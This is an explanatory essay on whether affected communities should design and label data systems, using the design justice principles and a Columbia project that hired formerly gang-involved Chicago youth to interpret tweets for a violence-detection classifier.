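# Should affected communities be the experts who design and label data systems?

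## What design justice asks for, and how labelled data shapes a system

Design justice is the view that design should be led by, and answer to, the people it affects most, especially those whom design usually disadvantages. It developed among designers, artists and community organisers who were thinking about coats, watches and city plans. Machine learning adds a step to design, because people usually have to label examples before a program can learn to recognise a threat or an insult. Their labels become the standard for judging the program, so the people who label do part of the design, whatever their job title. A Columbia University project applied this idea by hiring formerly gang-involved young people in Chicago to interpret tweets. How far such an arrangement satisfies design justice depends on what the principles ask for and where they could apply in the making of a data system.

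### The Design Justice Network and its principles

On 21 June 2015, thirty people met at the Allied Media Conference, a Detroit gathering of people who use media to bring about social change. The Design Justice Network's *Principles for Design Justice*, a self-published magazine, records how they examined three well-intentioned local projects: a winter coat for homeless people that converts into a sleeping bag, a luxury watch company proud of its Detroit workforce, and an economic development non-profit. For each project, they sorted the people involved into overlapping circles according to who took part in the design, who benefited and who was harmed. They placed homeless Detroiters in both the benefit and harm circles because the coat kept them warm but, in the group's judgement, also distracted from the causes of their poverty.

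The Network grew out of that session. Thirty designers and organisers met in Detroit again in June 2016 to work on a shared definition, as Lee (2016), in *2016 Network Gathering*, reports, and Allied Media Projects' *Design Justice Network* now counts more than 2,700 signatories to the principles. There are ten of them, in a text that the Design Justice Network last revised in the summer of 2018. Four bear on who should make a data system:

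- Principle 2: centre the voices of the people whom the outcomes directly affect.
- Principle 5: treat the designer as "a facilitator rather than an expert".
- Principle 6: treat everyone as an expert "based on their own lived experience", meaning knowledge gained by living through something and not by studying it.
- Principle 8: work towards outcomes that the community leads and controls.

No single principle states that affected people should lead. A team can centre people's voices and still take every decision itself. Principle 5 gives the designer a lesser role without saying who should lead instead. Only Principle 8 mentions leading and controlling, as something to work towards. Still, it is fair to read the principles together as calling for affected people to lead, and the Network's own vision statement calls for design "truly led by" the experiences of marginalised people. In the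 paper *Design Justice*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, a member of the Network's steering committee, argues more broadly for a fairer distribution of design's benefits and burdens, meaningful participation in its decisions, and recognition of the knowledge that communities already have. A project might achieve some of these aims without the others, for example by respecting people's knowledge and paying them well for it while building something they would have refused.

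The 2015 draft called people experts "in their own experiences", which is hard to deny. The 2018 text calls them experts on the basis of that experience, and leaves open what the expertise covers. The change matters for labelling because someone who labels data is nearly always reading somebody else's words.

### How a labelled dataset is made

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign categories to new ones. People called annotators label the examples by attaching a category to each one, a process known as annotation. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of such work. They describe a common sequence in which a team designs the task, recruits and trains annotators, checks the quality of the labels and settles on a final set. In *What Majority Labels Hide*,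 Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a dataset of YouTube comments to train and test detectors of sexism in Arabic. Their dataset shows how much each step affects the final labels.

The team first picked 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's appearance, and collected 77,603 comments from them. Sexist comments are rare, so the researchers used a language model to flag likely ones and sampled those more heavily. The model flagged 16.8% of all the comments, but flagged comments made up 41.9% of the sample. The model's classifications had therefore already influenced which comments the annotators would see.

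The next step was to define the categories. The guidelines counted a comment as sexist when it belittled women, treated them unfairly, relied on stereotypes or excused harm against them, even if it attacked only one woman for being a woman. They described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, but annotators could answer only yes or no. Teams often test their categories before the main labelling begins. The *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommend that at least two experts independently label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles, compare results, and then add or merge categories where they disagreed. Annotators who join later can usually only apply the categories these experts chose.

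Even the choice of how much to label as one item affects the data. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. To raise agreement between labellers, the researcher's team moved from single sentences to longer stretches of dialogue. A sexual insinuation that a jury would have heard three times in one exchange was then counted only once.

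Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited nine annotators online, two men and one woman for each of the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects. A first pilot had asked only about country of residence, and some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest. After that, nationality, birthplace and residence all had to match. All nine were insider annotators by dialect and nationality, meaning they were members of the community that the data came from, but only the three women were also insiders as possible targets of sexism against women.

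The team then combined the annotators' labels for each comment into one, a step called aggregation. The usual method is majority vote, which means two men in a trio could outvote the woman on what demeans women. The trios disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

Finally, the researchers set aside a fifth of the comments for testing and trained on the rest. In the standard version, training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the majority labels. Testing measures how well the model reproduces the majority labels on the comments that were set aside.

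### What a label fixes

Suppose three annotators must label the post "Pull up tonight, we got something for you" as "threat" or "not a threat". It could be a threat or an invitation to a barbecue. Two annotators don't know the neighbourhood and choose "threat". The third has often seen the phrase in party invitations and chooses "not a threat". The label is decided by majority vote, so the post enters the dataset as a threat.

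If the post is in the training set, the classifier learns to treat similar wording as a sign of danger. If it is in the test set, a model that classifies it as an invitation loses a point. Developers who work to lower the error rate will then push the model towards the strangers' reading, and the improved score will look like progress. If one stranger had voted the other way, the same output would count as correct. The test cannot expose a mistake that all the labels share, because it only checks whether the model's output matches them.

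Labels in this role are called ground truth. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines ground truth as the labels assumed to be correct for training and evaluating models, and argues from a review of 346 papers that teams manufacture it through a series of choices. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the models they trained, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Terra, were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that had divided the annotators and on 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Because the majority label was assumed to be correct, a model counted as wrong on a divided comment when it agreed with the annotator who was outvoted.

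Even when annotators all agree, their labels may depend on who they are. Of 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist and the trained models correctly passed, 35 gave women religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. One told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. Annotators from the same country with different religious views might have labelled it sexist, which would have made GPT-5.6 Terra's answer correct.

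The two cases differ, though. The writer of the invented post either meant a threat or did not, and a neighbour may know more about that than a stranger does. Knowing the writer's intention would not settle whether modesty advice demeans women. Harvey and colleagues distinguish "impossibility", where the item lacks the information needed to label it, from "subjectivity", where the label depends on the annotator's values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models this distinction statistically. Its model starts with one shared true value for each item and lets each annotator's own truth depart from it, separately from the item's difficulty and the annotator's habitual leanings and momentary slips. A single ground truth is a reasonable target when those personal departures are negligible, but when they are large, a single label hides a real difference of view.

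Teams usually check their labels by measuring annotator agreement, that is, how often annotators give the same label. Since people who guess will sometimes match, the common measures correct for chance. Kappa is the best known:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In the Arabic data, two annotators of the same comment agreed about 77% of the time, based on the published vote counts. They labelled about 42% of comments "sexist", so chance alone would have given about 51% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.53, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

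A high kappa shows that annotators agree with one another, but they can agree and still be wrong, as when three strangers all misread the barbecue post in the same way. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this and pursued high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect it. This is a particular problem for insider annotators, because in a mixed group the person who knows something the others do not will show up in the figures as a source of disagreement.

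### The decisions a community could take

Affected people could have a say in more than labelling. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, suggest asking of any participatory project why it wants participation, who is involved, what form their part takes and which decisions are open to them. The last question matters most here. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, names five areas in which people might influence decisions: defining the problem, governing the data, developing the model, setting the conditions of its use, and oversight. For a system that processes posts, these areas break down into smaller decisions.

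| Decision | What it settles for the invented post |
|---|---|
| Label single items | Threat or invitation? |
| Reject an item as unreadable | Drop it, or look at the conversation around it? |
| Write the categories | Is "threat" the right question, or does the team also need "joke" and "boast"? |
| Choose the annotators | Strangers, neighbours, or friends of the person who posted? |
| Set the aggregation rule | Can one neighbour outweigh two strangers? |
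| Choose the data | Whose posts does the team collect, and did they consent? |
| Define success | Is it worse to miss a threat or to flag a barbecue? |
| Control the use | Does an alert go to a youth worker or to the police? |
| Build, refuse or stop | Should any program read these posts at all? |

A community can control some of these decisions without the others, and decisions in the lower rows can undo those in the upper ones. For example, an annotator may interpret every post correctly and still have no say over who receives the alerts. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) class labelling as "participation as work", and their examples include the online pieceworkers who labelled millions of photographs for image recognition. Control over even the top row may be shrinking. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from writing labels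 to checking a machine's suggestions, and report that checkers tend to confirm whatever looks plausible.

### Arnstein's ladder and the Scandinavian workplace

City planners faced the same difficulty half a century earlier. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor American neighbourhoods and ranked participation by how much power it gave residents. The ladder has eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials try to "educate" or "cure" residents. Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism, in which residents hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide. Partnership gives residents a share in decisions, delegated power gives them the dominant say, and citizen control puts them in charge of the programme. Arnstein warned that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc,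 and that poor people can be hired on any rung, whether to co-opt them, placate them or use their skills. Hiring residents as annotators therefore does not show which rung a project is on. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and puts user surveys and one-off consultations on its middle rungs.

Participatory design, in which the people who will live or work with a system help design it, began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union started its own research into the computer systems entering its members' factories. Ehn, a researcher on the later Swedish projects, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the first plan, in which researchers led the studies, failed because the union could not apply the findings to daily work. Local unions then chose the problems, and researchers assisted. Agreements with employers in 1974 and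 1975 gave workers' representatives access to technical documentation and created a new post, the data shop steward. At a Swedish locomotive repair shop, union members who sat on management's project groups found that the basic question of how the work would be planned never reached the agenda, and the union ran its own investigation. Labour agreements guaranteed these workers significant control over the outcome, as Kuhn and Winograd (1996) point out in *Participatory Design*, but people whose posts end up in a dataset seldom have a union to represent them or an employer to bargain with.

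Three positions on affected communities and data systems follow from these histories and principles. The first is that affected people should lead, because they know things outsiders miss and have to live with the results. The second is that being affected by a system does not make someone a domain expert, a person a team consults for their knowledge of the data's subject. The third is that participation can fail to shift power. At worst, it becomes what Sloane and colleagues call participation-washing, in which the appearance of participation lends legitimacy to decisions the participants did not shape.

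## The Chicago project that hired formerly gang-involved youth

Supporters of each position can find support in the Gang Intervention and Computer Science Project, a collaboration between social workers and computer scientists at Columbia University. They wanted a program that could interpret the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago, so they hired young men who had left gangs to explain what the tweets meant. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018; in print 2020) describes the work and calls the young men domain experts, a title data scientists usually give to doctors or lawyers.

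### Grief, threats and a two-day window

Outreach workers in some Chicago neighbourhoods were already searching social media by hand for arguments they might calm before anyone was shot, but there were far too many posts for this to work in an emergency. The team planned a classifier that would sort tweets into "aggression" (insults, threats, talk of violence or revenge), "loss" (grief, trauma, sadness, mentions of a death or a jailing) and "other". Social workers and outreach workers would review the tweets in the first two groups.

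The researchers included loss because they had noticed that threats often followed grief. Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, using 2,256 tweets from 235 users. In their statistical model, a tweet about loss was followed by 13% more aggressive tweets the next day and 21% more the day after, with no clear effect from the third day on. A counsellor might therefore have about two days to reach a grieving teenager. However, only 25 of the users ever went from loss to aggression, and the model predicted aggressive tweets, not shootings.

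### The tweets and the two interpreters

The project's data started with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a self-identified gang member who posted more than 27,000 tweets between December 2011 and her death in April 2014, when she was 17. *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2016) describes the project's first round, which used 820 tweets by Barnes and people she communicated with. Most of the tweets came from the weeks around her death and the police killing of a friend.

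In February 2017 the team built a larger corpus from the last 200 tweets of each of 279 users. Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018) report in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* that the team found 214 of them by following connections outward from the 14 people Barnes communicated with most, and took the other 65 from her list of followers. Frey and colleagues say that all the users had suggested some gang connection on Twitter. They also note that young people in these neighbourhoods pick up gang language from music and friends, and that someone who claims a gang may be posturing. The corpus could therefore easily include people who were never in a gang.

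To find interpreters, the researchers went to a Chicago organisation that runs violence-prevention programmes. Its executive director, a social worker, picked two young men, one Black and one Latino, for their past gang involvement, their exposure to violence and their willingness to take part. Both had recently finished a programme meant to keep them out of gangs and prison, and one had just moved to a different community. Columbia's School of Social Work hired them, gave them tablets and keyboards, and had an experienced youth worker train them. Blevins and colleagues describe the two young men hired for the first round as 18-year-old African Americans, so they may have been a different pair.

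During training, the two men did not think they knew anything special. They read posts for danger automatically, to get around safely, and could not tell which parts of this skill an outsider would lack. Their explanations therefore left out what the researchers needed. The team had them annotate tweets alongside people who knew nothing about gangs, which made the gaps obvious. They moved on to a practice set only after this.

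From the start, the young men had the lived experience that counts as expertise under the design justice principles, but it became useful to the project only after someone arranged for them to see what other people didn't know.

### From 185 tweets to a labelled corpus

The two men then worked through 185 tweets remotely, in a password-protected spreadsheet. For each one they explained the meaning, the emojis and hashtags, and any offline events it referred to. The interpreter explained one tweet, which never mentioned a crime, as advice against informing on a partner after an arrest, because you will get out eventually and face the consequences. He took the emoji as a sign that the writer had been through this himself.

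The two men sometimes disagreed, which Frey and colleagues attribute to the men's different experiences. They say they valued having several perspectives on a post because they were not looking for a single right translation.

These interpretations became training material for master's students in social work, who did most of the labelling. The students also studied gang territories, local news, YouTube videos and the accounts of gang-involved young people. They practised on 100 posts and 20 accounts while a more experienced lab member checked their work against the young men's readings. After that, each student interpreted 100 tweets a week, with two students labelling each tweet.

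Outsiders can learn part of the young men's language, at least while someone is there to teach them. One student came across a tweet that neither young man had interpreted, in which emojis replaced several words. The young men had earlier explained that clapping hands meant shooting and that "lacking" meant being caught off guard, so the student worked out that the writer was warning people not to go out without a gun.

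The young men worked less often once they had little new to add about the language in general. They answered questions and labelled a random sample of posts. When two students disagreed, either one of the young men or a subject expert from the lab decided. If a young man was deciding, he saw both readings and picked the more accurate one.

This arrangement gave him real authority over the tweets that reached him, but few did. Chang and colleagues report that two people labelled a subset of 3,000 tweets and agreed with a kappa of 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss before anyone settled their differences. If aggression was as rare in that subset as in their labelled data as a whole, the two annotators disagreed about it on only roughly 20 tweets, and about loss on roughly 130. A tweet that both students misread in the same way would have come up for review only if it fell into the random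 sample.

### A song lyric and a dead rival

Two of the tweets in Frey and colleagues' article show what the young men could add. In the first, the writer denies killing someone's friend ("aint kill yo mans") or knowing him. A careful outsider would probably take this as a reference to a real shooting, and a student might well label it aggression. The young men recognised the words as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, so the writer may just have been listening to the song.

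People can also taunt each other with lyrics, so Frey and colleagues treat a lyric as harmless only when nothing else around it suggests a conflict. Still, the team found quoted lyrics throughout the corpus, and would have labelled many of them as aggression without the young men's help.

The writer of the other tweet is "Jay Smokin" and thinking about someone called DMoney. The young men explained that Jay belonged to a rival gang and that the writer had allegedly killed him. They said that naming the drug after Jay was a way to insult his gang and boast about his death. DMoney was a friend of the writer whom the police had shot dead. An outsider would see a person smoking marijuana and missing a friend, but would not recognize the boast or know that the friend had been killed.

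In another tweet from Chang and colleagues' data, a different writer talks about smoking "Dat DMoney". This writer belongs to the other side and is insulting the man mourned in the first tweet. A reader could not tell these two uses apart with a dictionary of slang, and would have to know who DMoney was, that he is dead, and which gang the writer is close to.

Misreading the lyric would raise a false alarm, and misreading the insult in the marijuana tweet would miss a real provocation. A keyword list is likely to get both wrong, since the lyric contains "kill" and the marijuana tweet contains no violent word.

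### Contextual Analysis of Social Media

The students followed a fixed procedure that made them look for this kind of context before they chose a label. Patton, Frey and colleagues later presented it as a general method in *Contextual Analysis of Social Media* (2020). An annotator goes through it in this order:

1. Write down a first interpretation of the post without looking at any context, so that your assumptions are on record.
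2. Go through the text, emojis and hashtags, and look up whatever you don't know.
3. Look at the author and the people the author communicates with.
4. Check whether the post refers to something that happened offline.
5. See how far the post has travelled and how others have responded.
6. Go back to the first interpretation, compare it with what you now think, and write down the evidence for any change.

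An annotator would first read the "Jay Smokin" tweet as being about marijuana. Looking up the words would not help much, but the author's other tweets would, because many of them call marijuana by the same name. A search for a local death might then explain why. The final step leaves a written record, so a reviewer can see whether the annotator found evidence or guessed.

The method grew out of a six-step analysis that Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016) set out in *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*. It is deliberately slow, and these students each handled 100 tweets a week, whereas commercial labelling usually pays people to work quickly. It also depends on someone having the relevant knowledge, because an annotator can follow every step and still miss the Lil Durk lyric if nothing in the feed identifies it.

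### How well the programs worked

The figure Frey and colleagues cite is for part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Classifiers of that period often used these tags as inputs. A standard tagger trained on newspapers tagged only 34.8% of the words in the Chicago tweets correctly. One that Carnegie Mellon University had built for Twitter got 81.5% right, and the project's own tagger got 89.8%.

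Those numbers come from the development set, the tweets the team used while adjusting its system. On the separate test set, Blevins and colleagues reported 81.5% for their tagger and 78.0% for Carnegie Mellon's, so the lead shrank from about eight points to three and a half. They suspected that differences in people's tagging habits explained the fall.

It is hard to credit the young men with much of that lead. Frey and colleagues say that the young men's interpretations informed the tagger, but it learned from 616 tweets that the research team had tagged by hand. Blevins and colleagues admit that the people who tagged those tweets often didn't know the vocabulary. One person read "stony spot" as an ordinary phrase, while another took it for the name of a place. When the team removed one source of information at a time, they found that short sequences of letters helped most, but nobody tested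 the tagger without the young men's interpretations.

The classifier is a better test of the project's purpose. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because 3,873 of the 4,936 tweets in Chang and colleagues' labelled data were "other", so a program that called everything "other" would be right 78% of the time. Researchers use two different measures for each category. Precision is the share of the program's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant posts that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

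F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of all the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

In *Contextual Analysis of Social Media*, a classifier trained on the hand-labelled tweets reached a macro-F1 of 64.26 out of 100, well above the 52.00 reached by one trained on labels that a program had assigned from keywords. But the better classifier did much worse on aggression than its average across categories. Its precision there was 50% and its recall 27.6%, giving an F1 of about 36, so the other two categories must have averaged close to 80.

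Suppose the classifier runs on a collection of tweets that includes 100 aggressive ones. It finds about 28 of them and misses 72. It also flags about 28 harmless tweets as aggressive. An outreach worker could perhaps tolerate half the alerts being wrong, since a person would check each one. The missed tweets are a worse problem for a system meant to give early warning, because nobody checks a tweet it didn't flag.

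The comparison also doesn't show what community members contributed. Unlike keyword labels, hand labels came from a person who read the tweet, looked at the context, followed a procedure and had a colleague who could disagree. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A model trained on hand labels also has an advantage when it is tested against hand labels. To isolate the young men's contribution, the team would have needed a second group of students who followed the same procedure without access to the young men, and then a classifier trained on each group's labels. Patton's group did compare community members' labels with students' labels in a separate experiment, but that comparison doesn't show whether the program improved.

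Other versions of the classifier made different mistakes. Chang and colleagues used a neural network that also drew on the writer's recent tweets and exchanges with other users. It reached a macro-F1 of 69.8, with a precision of 38.3% and a recall of 46.4% on aggression. For every 100 aggressive tweets, it would find 46 and raise about 75 false alarms. They had only 329 aggressive tweets, which partly explains why the category was so difficult.

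Blevins and colleagues had earlier reported a much higher recall on aggression, 92%, but their test set had only 102 tweets. Their program also worked in two stages, and the first caught only 80% of the tweets that expressed aggression or loss, so the 92% can only refer to tweets that had passed the first stage.

In Chang and colleagues' paper, the network's performance depended on whose tweets it learned language from. It represented each word by a list of numbers learned from the way people use it. Learning these from about a million tweets by the 279 users gave a macro-F1 of 67.2. A similar number of tweets in African American English gave 61.2, and tweets from the part of the South Side where the gangs were based gave 62.5. Neither did better than starting with random numbers, which gave 62.9.

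This result supports the idea that meaning in these tweets is extremely local, more so than race or even neighbourhood would predict. It less clearly supports hiring anyone from the community, because the program learned the local vocabulary from automatically collected tweets, without anyone in the network explaining a word. A team could use the result to justify either bringing in community members or working without them.

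All these classifiers predate the routine use of large language models for this kind of work, so their scores don't indicate how a current model would handle the same tweets. The questions of who supplied the labels and who decided what they were for apply to any type of model.

### Which decisions the young men made

In the Chicago project, most decisions that shape a data system, from how to label a single post to whether to build the system at all, can be traced to a specific person or group.

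| Decision | Who took it in Chicago |
|---|---|
| Label single items | The young men interpreted 185 tweets and later a random sample; students labelled most of the rest |
| Write the categories | Social workers, drawing on the young men's interpretations |
| Choose the annotators | A violence-prevention organisation picked the young men, and Columbia hired them |
| Set the aggregation rule | Researchers, who let a young man or a lab member settle disagreements |
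| Choose the data | Researchers |
| Define success | Researchers |
| Control the use | Researchers, who decided not to share the data with the police |
| Build, refuse or stop | Researchers |

The young men's influence was greatest at the top of the table, where it was considerable. In the first round, the hired pair also joined the coding meetings by phone and discussed their readings with the social workers and computer scientists.

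Social workers in the first round drew up 26 themes, which the team then merged into three categories because that suited the data and made the task easier for a program. "Aggression" covered insults, threats and bragging, but also "hypervigilance" and challenges to authority. A post about constantly watching one's back could therefore count as aggressive. Even if a young man from the neighbourhood explained that the writer was frightened, the tweet would still go into the same category as a death threat.

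The "Jay Smokin" tweet expresses both grief and contempt, but each tweet could have only one of the three labels. The social workers wanted to reach people in mourning before they turned to revenge, so they would surely want to understand a tweet that shows both at once. A single label leaves out most of what the young men explained about it.

Frey and colleagues acknowledge that they used only Twitter and that two people could not represent a whole community, particularly since each had a different relationship to the local gangs. They were considering focus groups instead. The procedure also kept changing, which made it hard to retrain the young men, and the project may have lost some of their knowledge as a result. The researchers write that domain experts should take part in creating solutions and in many other aspects of research, and they list finding ways to do this as future work.

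The last limitation they list is the most serious for a project of this kind. They conclude that there may be no one right answer about what a post means, because each interpreter brings their own upbringing, biases and past trauma. This is hard to reconcile with a classifier, which needs one label per tweet, and with the claim that insiders make the labels more accurate. That claim is easier to defend when the question is factual, such as whether the words are from a Lil Durk song, which the young men got right. But two people who grew up a few streets apart could reasonably disagree about whether a boast about a dead rival is a threat, an insult or a performance for friends.

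### What the group did next

In 2016 Patton and colleagues intended to give their tools to "government and community organizations" working to reduce gang violence. By 2018 they planned to work only with community organisations. Around the start of 2021, Patton said in the Verizon company feature *Using AI and the human eye to spot social media posts* that the team had wanted to intervene in real time but had "not engaged because of the ethics". The group was developing the tools but not deploying them. Patton added that AI might turn out to be bad at identifying violent language and good at finding resources for people.

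Patton's research group, SAFELab, moved from Columbia to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022. Its ethics guidelines now call for an advisory board that includes formerly gang-involved young people to meet monthly, and for community members to check decisions about analysis and labelling. This formally gives them a say in matters that the two men in Chicago did not control, though the guidelines do not give the board a veto.

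The lab has also built a training website, InterpretMe, for teachers, journalists and police officers. It puts them in a fictional situation with a worrying post and makes them look for context before they react. Young people at a community justice centre in Brooklyn helped interpret the posts used to develop it. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Young People Make Threats on Social Media, Do They Mean It?*, the lab tried the training on 60 teachers, 50 journalists and 30 law enforcement officials, and scores for bias fell in all three groups. The scores came from surveys just before and after the course, so they don't show whether anyone later treated a real teenager differently. The lab planned to add machine learning next, building on its experience with the Chicago model.

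The project needed new local interpreters because little of this knowledge applies in other cities. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the purple grinning devil emoji has a sexual meaning in New York, but in Chicago, next to an implied threat, it can signal that violence is imminent.

The project first treated grief as a warning sign for aggression, but later work studies it in its own right. According to Penn SP2, the university's school of social policy, a later paper led by Nathan Aguilar, a doctoral student at SAFELab, examines how gang-affiliated Black youth use pictures and emojis on Twitter to remember the dead. Moser (2025) reported in December that Patton and collaborators had proposed a framework for AI systems designed to increase joy.

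The partnership with Columbia's computer scientists also continued. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined 12 collections of text used to train language models. The team, which included Patton and Kathleen McKeown from the Chicago project, found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. Three native speakers annotated a sample of the texts. All had studied linguistics or computational linguistics, so the team no longer had to choose between lived experience and formal training. The annotators largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa = 0.62), but their agreement on whether a text was stereotypical or harmful was no better than chance (kappa = −0.02).

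Proposals for early warning continue. In *Social Media Fuels Community Violence. Prevention Needs an Upgrade* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, Patton, Thomas Abt and Joseph Richardson Jr. write that most of what young people do online is harmless but that prevention services can't keep up with the conflicts that do escalate. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, they propose "ethical early warning systems" aimed at calming conflicts, community-led online intervention roles, and clear standards for telling credible threats from protected expression.

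## The argument that affected people should lead

Sasha Costanza-Chock set out much of the case for community leadership in a 2018 conference paper, *Design Justice*, and expanded it in a 2020 book of the same name. In the book's second chapter, *Design Practices*, Costanza-Chock writes that designers must involve the people a design most directly affects, both "because justice demands it" and because those people's knowledge will produce ideas that an outsider would be very unlikely to have.

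Someone could accept the argument from knowledge without the argument from justice, or the reverse. A scanner manufacturer might hire trans testers only to reduce false alarms, and let them go once the alarms stopped. A city might give tenants control of a housing database because they have to live with its decisions, even if it expected them to run it no better than officials did.

### A scanner with two buttons

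In June 2017 Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, went through airport security in Detroit on the way home to Boston. Before the body scanner can check a traveller, an officer has to press a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The scanner then compares the traveller's shape with a statistical norm for that sex. *Design Justice* explains that the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer presses "female" and their chest if the officer presses "male". Either way, an officer has to search them by hand. The rules call for an officer of the gender that the traveller presents as, which doesn't help someone who presents as neither.

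Costanza-Chock notes that people labelled and classified data to train this system. Better labelling would not have prevented the search, because whoever chose the categories had provided only male and female, and neither fitted this traveller. The officer choosing a button and the annotator sorting body scans could only pick one of those two, however careful they were.

Costanza-Chock uses the term "matrix of domination" to explain who bears such burdens. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced it in 1990 for the way race, class, gender and other systems of inequality interlock. The same airport checks also fall heavily on Black women, whose hair is often searched, on Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads, and on disabled people with prostheses. Someone who belongs to several of these groups faces several risks at once.

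Collins also stresses that almost everyone gets a mixture of penalty and privilege. Costanza-Chock, for example, expected a humiliating search at the checkpoint but, as a white American employed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not have to fear detention or deportation.

Looking at one kind of inequality at a time can hide a burden completely. Costanza-Chock retells a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous, in which Black women sued General Motors for discrimination. The court concluded that they had no claim because the company hired women and Black people, even though the women were white and the Black people were men. A team that tested a classifier separately for women and for Black people could make the same mistake.

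### The argument from justice

Costanza-Chock doesn't set this argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Every design gives some people benefits and other people burdens.
2. The people who carry the heaviest burdens usually have the least say in the design.
3. People who carry the burdens of a decision, especially people already at a disadvantage, are entitled to control it.
4. They should therefore lead the design and own what it produces.

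None of these steps depends on the quality of the product, and the argument from justice would be just as strong if diverse teams lost money. In *Design Practices*, Costanza-Chock is wary of people who defend inclusion by its results. Costanza-Chock cites a McKinsey study of 366 firms, which found that in the United States each 10% increase in the racial and ethnic diversity of senior executives was associated with 0.8% higher earnings. Costanza-Chock objects that managers who reason this way treat diversity as another way to make a profit and leave the underlying inequality alone.

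The third step is the most questionable. Airline passengers' lives depend on engine maintenance, but few people think passengers should direct it. Choosing how many gender categories a scanner uses is different, because that choice determines which travellers an officer will treat as suspicious, and an engineering degree doesn't qualify anyone to decide that. The argument is strongest for decisions like this one, about whom a system should burden and for what purpose.

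Most systems affect many people, so supporters of this argument also have to decide which of them should lead. Costanza-Chock gives the example of a project on gentrification. A conventional team might bring together long-time residents, wealthier newcomers, landlords, developers and city officials, and try to balance their interests. A design justice team might talk to all of them during its research, but would then work under the leadership of organisations representing the people whom displacement harms most, rather than everyone with a stake.

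### "Nothing about us without us"

Costanza-Chock takes the chapter's subtitle from the disability movement, whose activists popularised the phrase "nothing about us without us" in the 1980s and 1990s. Over time, the movement pushed to change how people understood disability. In the medical model, disability is a fault in someone's body, so a designer might look for a device that gets a wheelchair user walking. In the social model, a building with no ramp is part of what disables them. A wheelchair user hired to test walking devices could give excellent feedback and never get the chance to ask for a ramp.

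In 1998 David Werner used the slogan as the title of a book about developing technology "for, by and with disabled persons". Costanza-Chock and colleagues applied it to software in *#MoreThanCode*, a study that drew on interviews with 109 people who work on technology for social justice. The first of its five recommendations opens with the slogan and calls for "concrete community accountability mechanisms".

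Taken literally, the slogan only forbids excluding people. A company could invite one disabled adviser to every meeting, ignore all the advice and still claim to have done nothing "without" disabled people. Costanza-Chock wants much more than presence, and the movement's history supports this stronger reading of the slogan. Activists used protest, lawsuits and lobbying to win the Americans with Disabilities Act and enforceable accessibility standards, which designers have to follow whether or not they agree with them. Costanza-Chock calls these victories partial, but they show that a community can gain formal power over design.

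### The argument from knowledge

Designers often try to imagine what it is like to be someone else. In a disability simulation, for example, a non-disabled person tries to get around in a wheelchair. Costanza-Chock cites a meta-analysis that discredited these simulations. Participants lack the skills that regular wheelchair users develop, so they overestimate what disability takes away and tend to think of fixing the body before changing the building.

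Asking people what they need is better, but needs can be hard to explain. The management scholar Eric von Hippel found that users often modify products themselves because explaining an unusual need to the manufacturer takes too much effort. Costanza-Chock adds that the less a user has in common with the designers, the more effort the explanation takes.

Several people in *#MoreThanCode* described projects that failed because the designers didn't know enough. One foundation paid for a tool to help low-income workers claim a tax credit. Many people used the English version, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese ones. The funder who described the project wasn't sure whether the problem was the delivery, the outreach or the cultural fit. Stories like this fit the argument but don't test it, because nobody built a community-led version for comparison.

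Standpoint theory gives a more general reason to expect affected people to notice what others miss. It began with the Marxist claim that workers are better placed than factory owners to see how owners exploit them. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminists such as Dorothy Smith and Nancy Hartsock extended this claim to women. As Tilton and Toole summarise Hartsock's reasoning in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, women could see more easily than men that society enforces gender roles, because they were the ones it punished for stepping out of them. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that people at the margins can produce knowledge that is "less partial and distorted", because it is less likely to contain the unexamined assumptions of people in power.

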